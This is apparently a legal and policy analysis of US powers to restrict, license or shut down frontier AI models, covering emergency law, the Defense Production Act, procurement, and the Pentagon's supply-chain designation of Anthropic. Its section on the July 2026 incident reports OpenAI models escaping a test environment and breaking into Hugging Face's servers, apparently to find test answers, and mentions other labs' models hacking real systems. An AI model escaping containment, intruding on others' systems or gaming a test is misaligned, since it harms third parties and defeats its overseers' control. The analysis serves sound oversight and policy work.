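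Formal licensing would also delay developers, but it would at least give them a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal, which the informal system does not. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

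Commerce could make its approach more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that have no classification yet. Developers could then tell in advance whether a model was likely to need a license. This would not resolve whether remote access counts as an export.

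### What IEEPA adds

IEEPA covers transactions, so a president can use it without showing that anyone exported anything. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Selling a model subscription to a foreign company is such a dealing, even if the customer never receives any technology. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its Russia sanctions.

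| | ECRA | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Not needed | Needed, over a mainly foreign threat |
| What it regulates | Exports and releases of items; some support by US persons | Transactions with a foreign interest |
| Foreigners' remote use of a model | Doubtful | Easier to cover |
| Americans' use at home | Not covered | Generally not covered |
| Published or informational material | Exempt under BIS's own regulations | Exempt under the statute |
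| Quickest tool | Letter to a named developer | Sanctions on named foreign persons |

Emergency law requires a real foreign threat. A Chinese hacking unit that uses an American model to attack power companies would qualify. A jailbreak that anyone could use is harder to classify as a foreign threat, because the danger comes as much from domestic users as from foreign spies. Government lawyers might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders have an interest in its models even when Americans use them. That reading would bring much of American business under emergency law, and a judge would probably resist it.

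A president might be able to use an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one. The closest fit is the 2015 emergency that Biden relied on for his cloud rules. Another, declared in Executive Order 13873 of 2019, concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, that order is a poor basis for restricting an American model because it was meant for technology coming into the country.

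The main obstacle is the exception for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information in any format, including publications, films and photographs. Some material controlled under other laws is not protected. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this provision when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

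A developer would argue that a model's answers are this kind of material because users receive text and images. The Treasury has long read the exception as protecting only works that already exist in full at the time of the transaction. Under that reading, the exception would not protect an answer that a model has yet to write, but it might protect a finished file of model weights. The government could then have more trouble using IEEPA to stop a foreigner from downloading an open-weight model than from using a closed one. Courts have not decided whether weights are informational. Legion's lawsuit also invoked the exception against the Commerce letter, but the letter rested on ECRA, which has no such exception.

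The president's authority under IEEPA is strongest against particular foreign users. The Treasury could add a hacking group and its front companies to its sanctions list, which would make it illegal for American developers to deal with them. The developers would still have to recognize those customers, who would probably sign up under false names.

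## Emergency powers over computing and running systems

No existing law clearly lets a president order an American developer to switch off a model running on the developer's own computers. Export controls and sanctions cut off users, which does little good when the model itself is carrying out an attack. Three provisions might help, though Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind: Title I of the DPA, which covers priority orders and allocations; section 708 of the same act, which covers agreements among competitors; and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers radio and comes closest to a shutdown power.

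In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the main model involved on its own initiative, so the incident did not test what the government could have done if OpenAI had refused.

### What an emergency declaration does

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency. A declaration creates no new powers. It makes available the emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and the conditions in those statutes still apply. The procedure is short:

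- The president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register.
- The president names the statutes the government will use, in the proclamation or in a later executive order. Agencies can't use an emergency power until the president has named the statute that contains it.
- The president and the agencies keep a record of their emergency orders, and the president reports the costs to Congress every six months.
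- The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The president can end it sooner. Congress can too, by a joint resolution, but the president can veto that.

A president could complete the first two steps in an hour if the lawyers already knew which statute to name. According to the Institute for Law & AI, neither this act nor the Communications Act defines "national emergency". JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) objects that the president can therefore shut down radio networks with "zero Congressional oversight". This slightly overstates the case, because Congress can end the emergency, though it would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

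A company would have more success challenging the use of a particular statute than the emergency declaration itself. President Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, and it was still in force when he seized the steel mills, but he lost in court because no statute he was willing to use allowed the seizure.

Past emergencies offer little guidance on a domestic AI accident. By the institute's count, 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the act relied only or mainly on IEEPA, which requires a foreign threat. The Stafford Act and the Public Health Service Act provide for separate declarations, for disasters and disease respectively. These could help pay for generators or hospital care after an attack, but they wouldn't stop the model that caused it.

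Title I of the DPA requires no declaration. A U.S. House hearing record includes a draft bill that would require one before the president could use some Title I powers.

### Priority orders

A priority order makes a company fill a government order before its other orders. The Commerce Department's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, set two ratings. A "DO" order comes before any unrated order, and a "DX" order comes before both. Executive Order 13603 gives the secretary of commerce this power over computing, but only for programs that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has found in writing to promote the national defense.

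If investigators needed several thousand chips to analyze an attack, a rated order would put them ahead of a cloud company's commercial customers. Officials could perhaps also use a rated order to make a developer supply a less restricted model to the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, notes that restrictions on commercial frontier models hampered the company's defense.

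A priority order has to be for a purchase, though, and an instruction to stop running a model is hard to present as one. Officials might try to displace the model by renting a developer's entire computing cluster for a month under a DX rating. That would be expensive, and the developer might run the model elsewhere. If the government wasn't using the cluster, the order would also look like a pretext to a judge.

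### Allocations, and whether a production law can stop anything

An allocation order goes further than a priority order, because it determines who may have a resource and for what purpose. During the Korean War, officials divided steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian users. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2024 that nobody had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps because its legitimate scope was so uncertain. The power has probably also gone unused because Commerce's rules reserve allocations for cases where priority orders can't meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. In a large peacetime economy, putting the military's orders first is normally enough.

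The institute's statement needs one qualification. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Title I of the DPA to bar exporters from shipping scarce masks and gloves abroad without its approval. FEMA called this an allocation. It is the best modern precedent for using the DPA to prevent an activity, but the purpose was still to supply American hospitals.

In 1942, under an earlier law, the government made carmakers stop producing civilian cars so that their factories could make weapons. Under Commerce's current rules, a type of allocation order called a directive can still require a company to stop producing an item or stop using a facility for a particular purpose. A law about production can therefore be used to stop an activity, but it is less clear whether the government may use it that way when it doesn't want the resource for anything else.

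Government lawyers would begin with the text of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. A data center is a facility, and the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. They would argue that if a model running in a data center were attacking power companies, forbidding that use of the data center would directly protect infrastructure.

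The developer would reply that an allocation divides up something scarce. Commerce's rules refer to insufficient supply, and the attack has nothing to do with a shortage of chips. If the order controlled the general distribution of computing power in the civilian market, the government would also need the statutory finding that computing was scarce and critical. Under Executive Order 13603, that finding goes to the president through the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser, which would give White House security staff a direct role.

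The developer seems to have the better argument unless the government also has a real use for the computers. An order that moved chips from a dangerous model to the people repairing the damage would be much easier to defend than one that left them idle. Recent practice also favors the developer. During the pandemic, federal agencies used priority orders to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which Trump signed on July 30, concerns an inadequate supply of critical minerals. In October the administration announced up to $150 million to expand oil refining and storage, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

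The DPA's original Title II gave the president a stronger power, to requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who tried to take over a data center by calling the seizure an allocation would face the objection that Congress had withdrawn the power to requisition property.

Section 707 of the DPA would make companies more willing to obey an order of doubtful legality. Under this section, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that was ordered to cut off a customer could use this as a defense if the customer sued. It would not have this protection if officials had only asked it to act.

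### Letting competitors slow down together

Section 708 of the DPA gives companies an antitrust defense for government-approved agreements, though it can't compel anyone to join one. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed its next release while competitors carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. All three companies might have preferred to stop the riskiest tests until they had better containment, provided that their rivals stopped too. An approved agreement could have covered a joint pause of this kind.

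The procedure is slow:

1. The president finds that there may be a direct threat to national defense or to preparations for it, and can then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to approach them.
3. The official issues rules for making such agreements, after public notice and at least 30 days before they take effect.
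4. Companies and officials negotiate at meetings announced a week ahead. Someone keeps a verbatim transcript.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably do.

Trump delegated the section 708 power for the pandemic on March 27, 2020, and FEMA's agreement on medical supplies took effect nearly five months later, on August 17. The most recent use of section 708 is a June 11, 2026 determination, published in the Federal Register (2026), that production bottlenecks in munitions may threaten the national defense. Trump delegated that work to the secretary of war. A similar finding about AI agents that break into companies would be plausible.

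If an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure and the president personally determines that an agreement is necessary, the president can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the rules and notices later. The attorney general still has to approve. An attack that shut down part of the power grid would qualify. The intrusion at Hugging Face probably wouldn't, because a website for sharing AI models, though important to the industry, isn't vital to the country.

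An agreement to slow all frontier development would be difficult to approve. It would restrict output, which antitrust law is chiefly meant to prevent, and critics would say it protected the leading companies from start-ups. The attorney general could more easily approve a 90-day ban on one kind of dangerous test. The antitrust defense would apply only if the government actively supervised the agreement and the companies stayed within its terms. Officials who want this option in a crisis should therefore write the rules and a draft agreement beforehand.

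### Section 606(c) and the data center argument

Section 606(c) lets a president close certain radio stations and devices, remove their equipment, or have a federal department use them in return for compensation. The president may do this only after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve American neutrality, and in either case must consider it necessary for national security or defense.

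The power is older than the Communications Act. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania traces it to a 1912 radio law that let the president take over or shut stations in wartime or "public peril or disaster". During the Cold War it featured mainly in plans for governing after a nuclear attack. (Scholars often call it section 706, its number within the act since 1984.)

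Whether this power applies to AI depends on the definition of a covered device. The device must be capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers emit radiation in that range when they run. A server that hosts an AI system can also help with navigation, for instance by planning a route for a ship hundreds of miles away. The institute concludes that the definition could arguably cover most of the machines in a data center.

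There are good reasons to doubt that a court would accept the argument:

- The most natural reading is that the device's radio signal has to be useful for navigation. A server's stray emissions guide nobody, and its answers usually leave the building through a cable.
- According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended the section in 1951 to clarify the president's power over radio facilities that an enemy might use to navigate. Lawmakers were thinking of bombers following a radio beam.
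- Section 606(d) deals separately with facilities for communication by wire, and a president can close those only in a war or under a threat of war. If section 606(c) already covered every computer on a network, this stricter condition would be largely pointless.
- The Supreme Court has said that it expects clear language from Congress when the government claims a power of great economic importance. A power to shut the country's data centers would qualify, and radio navigation is an odd place to put it.

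Section 606(d) fits a data center better, since it covers "any facility or station for wire communication". If a hostile state were using stolen model weights to attack the United States, a president might plausibly proclaim a threat of war and use this power, but an accident in an American company's test environment isn't a threat of war.

The institute also wrote that no president had ever used section 606(c). That may be true of the current wording, but the code's notes list a wartime order of December 10, 1941, on the use and control of radio stations. That order would give a judge very little guidance on whether the section applies to servers.

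According to the same notes in a 2024 edition of the code, the president has delegated the powers in sections 606(c) and (d) to OSTP's director. The president must first make the proclamation and findings. The director could then sign an order closing a station or, on the broad reading, a data center. This is the main exception to OSTP's advisory role. OSTP's lawyers should assess the data center argument before anyone asks for such an order.

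Even a valid order would be imprecise, because it would shut down the equipment and everything else running on it, perhaps including a hospital's records or the military's own AI services. The penalty for companies is also light, with a fine of up to $5,000 for willfully disobeying. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for acting with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

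### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI believes they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, because they were looking for the answers to the test. These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

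| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8–9 | AI agents leave the test environment and reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | They compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems; Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own network |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the likely connection; OpenAI blocks the test |
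| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23 | OpenAI staff report the research model's family shut down and its weights locked away |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| July 29 | Staff find another version from the same family and shut it down |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

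The government's public response was modest. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. On July 31, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August.

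### Hour one, day one and week one

A president couldn't have used any of these powers to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face ended it about six days before OpenAI first noticed unusual activity that it later connected to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) recounts that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters the FBI heard about the breach before OpenAI realized what its agent had done. But until July 20 neither company had identified whose models were responsible, so officials wouldn't have known where to send a shutdown order.

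The useful test is therefore a harder version of the case, in which the agents are still active, officials know they belong to OpenAI, and the company hesitates.

| Time | Powers that fit | Who signs | What officials can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour one | CISA emergency directive; "is informed" letter | CISA's head; a Commerce official | That OpenAI stop the model and preserve its records |
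| Day one | Priority order for computing or expert help; section 606(c), on a doubtful reading | The commerce secretary; OSTP's director, after a presidential proclamation | That OpenAI stop the model, unless officials are prepared to rely on section 606(c) |
| Week one | DPA allocation order; section 705 demand for records | The commerce secretary | That OpenAI let government experts test the model, and that rivals pause similar tests |

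The most useful action in the first hour is a phone call. CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect from affected services, but it can't order OpenAI to do anything. Commerce could send an export control letter the same day, as it did with Anthropic in June. But running a model inside an American company isn't an export, so the letter would mostly keep OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model. The FBI could seek a warrant to seize servers as evidence, but a judge would have to find probable cause of a crime, and it isn't obvious who committed one when no person chose the target.

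The phone call itself needs preparation. Covino and colleagues found no federal duty to report incidents involving a company's internal models, and thought the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the state laws. In September, Axios reported that the White House's framework for reviewing models before release had no public standard for reporting incidents either. The NSC's staff could prepare without a new law by agreeing with each developer on who calls whom, at any hour, and who at the company has the authority to stop a model. Keeping companies talking to the government about attacks would also help. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, but it expires on December 11, 2026, the same day as most of the DPA, under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*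 (2026).

If OpenAI refused to cooperate, the president could proclaim an emergency by the end of the first day and have OSTP's director order a data center closed under section 606(c). OpenAI would sue and would probably win eventually. But the steel companies obeyed Truman's order under protest while they sued, and the Supreme Court did not rule against him until June 2, 1952, nearly eight weeks later. Even a legally weak order might therefore stop a dangerous model for long enough to be useful.

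The order might also fail within hours if a judge blocked it. The president would then have lost the company's cooperation and given every other developer a reason to consult lawyers before cooperating. A deeper objection is that a president who issues an order while expecting to lose in court is using the time before the ruling to exercise a power that Congress never granted. Many people would forgive that if lives were at immediate risk, but an intrusion like the one in July would be a poor reason to do it.

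Within a week, Commerce could finish the paperwork for an allocation order, ideally one that moved computing power from the model to the people repairing the damage it caused. Commerce could also use section 705 of the DPA to demand OpenAI's records of the incident. The section 708 process would have barely begun, because the ten-day consultation would still be under way.

In the real case, OpenAI blocked the test within about a day of its July 19 alert and stopped using the research model within a week. Supporters of voluntary cooperation can fairly cite this response. A company usually knows better than any official how to shut down its own system, and even OpenAI missed one version for several days. But OpenAI lost no sales by giving up a research prototype. The company said its products, which included GPT-5.6 with its normal safeguards, remained available throughout. An order to withdraw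 its best-selling model would test its willingness to cooperate much more severely.

Officials could also misjudge whether a system needs to be shut down. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. Government officials with less information would probably have made the same decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed on July 23, would let the government order a shutdown, but someone would still have to recognize the emergency in time.

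### If the system runs on someone else's computers

In July, the agents also broke into another organization's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from there. The models apparently kept running on OpenAI's computers. If a model were instead running on rented American servers, officials could go to the cloud company as well as the developer. The cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes and has less reason than the developer to protect the model.

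The powers are no stronger against a cloud company, but the difference between a request and an order matters more. A company that disconnects a paying customer at an official's request might be sued for breach of contract, though many cloud contracts allow suspension for attacks on others. An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would give the company the liability protection of section 707. A cautious company might therefore ask the government for an order and then decline to challenge it, so even an order with a weak legal basis could be enough to get the customer disconnected. Someone would first have to find the right account, which could be difficult because an agent using stolen credentials could be running under the name of a customer who knew nothing about it.

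If an American company owns servers abroad, officials can put pressure on its headquarters, although it is uncertain how far a DPA order reaches overseas. If a foreign company owns them, neither the DPA nor section 606(c) is likely to help. IEEPA becomes more useful in that case, because the danger comes from abroad and a foreign company has an interest in the transactions. The president could forbid Americans to supply the company with software, payments or network services. That could hurt the company badly within days, but it wouldn't switch off servers that were already running.

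The quickest lawful way to disable a hostile server overseas would usually be to ask the country where it is located. An ally's police might act within hours if they already knew the American officials calling them. If the host government refused or was behind the attack, the president could consider ordering a military cyber operation to disrupt the server. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case, the president might have firmer legal ground for that than for closing a data center in Virginia. However, the operation could provoke the host country, and it would fail if the model had already been copied elsewhere.

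## Powers the government has as a customer and funder

The federal government can put safety requirements in its contracts and grants without regulating anyone, because a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the money. A president has more freedom with contracts than with grants. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further than setting terms when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused a contract clause. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

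### The Procurement Act

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" for federal purchasing. Its purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for that purchasing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, courts have generally upheld orders under the act that have a "reasonably close nexus" to this purpose. The institute thought in 2024 that an order requiring safety conditions in all AI-related federal contracts would probably pass this lenient test.

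That forecast looks overstated for broad conditions. In 2021 President Biden required employees of federal contractors to be vaccinated against COVID-19, reasoning that healthy workers do the government's work more efficiently. Three federal appeals courts concluded that the act probably didn't allow this. In 2024 one appeals court upheld a minimum wage for contractors' workers, but another rejected it in *Nebraska v. Su*. Judges who ruled against these orders generally thought the act covered how the government buys things, not how its suppliers run their businesses.

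Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot. A contract clause that requires the developer to test it is clearly connected to economical purchasing, since a faulty product wastes money. A clause that bars the developer from releasing a different model to the public until officials have reviewed it is much closer to regulation. Government lawyers could argue that a company whose other products cause disasters is an unreliable supplier, but a judge who rejected the vaccine requirement would probably reject that argument too.

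A contract clause can spread quickly once officials add it to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchasing. Contracting officers then insert it into every new contract of the relevant type, and it may require contractors to impose the same terms on their subcontractors. The regulation already works this way for ozone-depleting chemicals, with detailed reporting and tracking requirements in contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners. One amendment on AI could reach every developer that sells to an agency and the cloud companies that resell those developers' models.

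The institute described an ambitious version in which contractors could not publish a sufficiently advanced model until it had passed specified safety procedures, which would amount to a licensing requirement for those companies. A developer with a large consumer business might give up federal money rather than delay a release. To narrow this gap in coverage, the government could also forbid contractors to deal with companies that ignored the conditions. The institute called this novel and aggressive but thought courts would probably uphold it. At the time, nobody had tried anything like it on an AI company.

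### Grants and the DNA synthesis framework

A president has a harder time imposing conditions on grants alone, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend for the general welfare. The institute expects most of these conditions to come from legislation, but notes that agencies often have wide discretion in running their grant programs, so an official may be able to add a condition that no statute mentions.

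OSTP has already set a technical condition of this kind. Some companies make DNA to order, and one of them could unknowingly sell a terrorist the parts of a dangerous virus. In his 2023 AI order, Biden told OSTP to write a framework to encourage these companies to screen their customers, and OSTP released it in April 2024. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. Those suppliers had to compare orders with known dangerous sequences, check that customers were legitimate and report suspicious requests. OSTP even chose the length of sequence they had to screen, 200 units of DNA at first and 50 from October 2026.

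The framework placed no legal duty on DNA companies, but a company that refused to screen would lose its federally funded customers, who make up much of the market for research supplies. Few frontier AI developers depend on grants, so a similar condition for AI would also have to work through customers. For example, OSTP could require university researchers with federal grants to train large models only on cloud services that met a standard for protecting model weights.

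In May 2025, just after the purchasing requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. He also wanted stronger enforcement, including the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. Anyone who wants to rely on the 2024 text should ask the funding agency which version, if any, it is applying.

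### Two laws on supply-chain risk

An agency that distrusts a supplier can ordinarily decline to renew its contract, or use formal procedures to suspend or debar it. Two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41, also allow an agency to exclude a technology supplier as a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) explains section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains section 4713.

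| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| The risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product in order to disrupt or spy on its use |
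| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | An agency's information technology more generally |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To Congress, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; an urgent national security interest can justify a delay |
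| Where to sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws let an agency bar a company from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts under them, but neither lets the agency forbid its contractors from using the company's products in unrelated business.

Before 2026, agencies had hardly used these powers in public. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found one reported case. It was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and it covered only intelligence agencies' contracts.

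### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and strikes targets by itself.

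In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. The Pentagon held that Congress and military commanders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto.

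Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

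Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed formal determinations under both statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

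Negotiations still continued. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment on March 2, and on March 4 he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the personnel office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cut off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. That is many times the value of the Pentagon agreement, so most of the pressure came from the measures' effect on Anthropic's other business.

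### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two statutes have different rules about which court hears a challenge. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation on March 26 and ruled against both on August 27.

Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Its lawyers argued that it would have treated a company that quietly refused the clause the same way. Lin was unconvinced, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security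 risk, and Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance".

She also rejected the Pentagon's account of the danger. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic couldn't do this because a deployed model doesn't change by itself, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

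That possibility can't be ruled out, because nobody can fully verify what a large model will do by testing it from outside. But the same is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque models. Its only remaining reason was its distrust of the company. Lin held that stubborn bargaining and public criticism don't make a supplier an "adversary" under section 3252.

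The government also failed to follow proper procedure. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond before excluding it. Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's own rules require it to come from an intelligence official. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

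Anthropic cited the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products, but Lin held that the company's brief references to procurement statutes didn't establish this. A president's power to direct what the executive branch buys is therefore much harder to challenge than a power to direct what a company does. A president still can't use purchasing to punish criticism or skip the process the Constitution requires.

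### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

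Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that the model would work when needed.

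The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to object. On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts interpreted some of the same events very differently. Lin noted that in one episode the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial Claude, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the refusals. In her account, the overseas dispute began with an executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

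The statutes' wording explains part of the disagreement. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so section 4713 may cover a friendly company whose product behaves unpredictably. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's posts, where the evidence of anger was strongest. But the differences on free speech and notice are harder to reconcile. The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. If so, accepting the clause wouldn't have removed the risk, so it is harder to treat Anthropic's refusal as the whole reason for the exclusion.

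Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* described her as critical of Hegseth's decision at the May argument. At the same argument, Katsas stressed that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's discussion of the law points to a different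 kind of threat.

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the wider boycott has no legal force.

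### Purchasing power as leverage over developers

Under the majority's reasoning, an agency can call a contract term essential, treat a company's refusal to accept it as grounds for doubting the product, and exclude the company from both contracts and subcontracts. The Pentagon used this power to remove a developer's safety restrictions. A later administration might try to use it to impose safety requirements, for example by excluding a developer that refused to let government experts test its models. The administration would still have to show a risk that someone would manipulate the product, but a developer that hides how its model behaves seems at least as worrying as one that publishes its restrictions.

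Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for giving the Pentagon this latitude. Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know before an operation whether the software will refuse an order. That is a good reason to buy a different product, but a weaker reason to exclude the company from every subcontract, particularly if the agency could require contractors to use another model for the sensitive work.

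The majority's approach has no obvious limit. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If those facts and a disagreement over terms are enough to justify exclusion, an agency could exclude almost any AI company it chose. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what conduct now counts as a risk.

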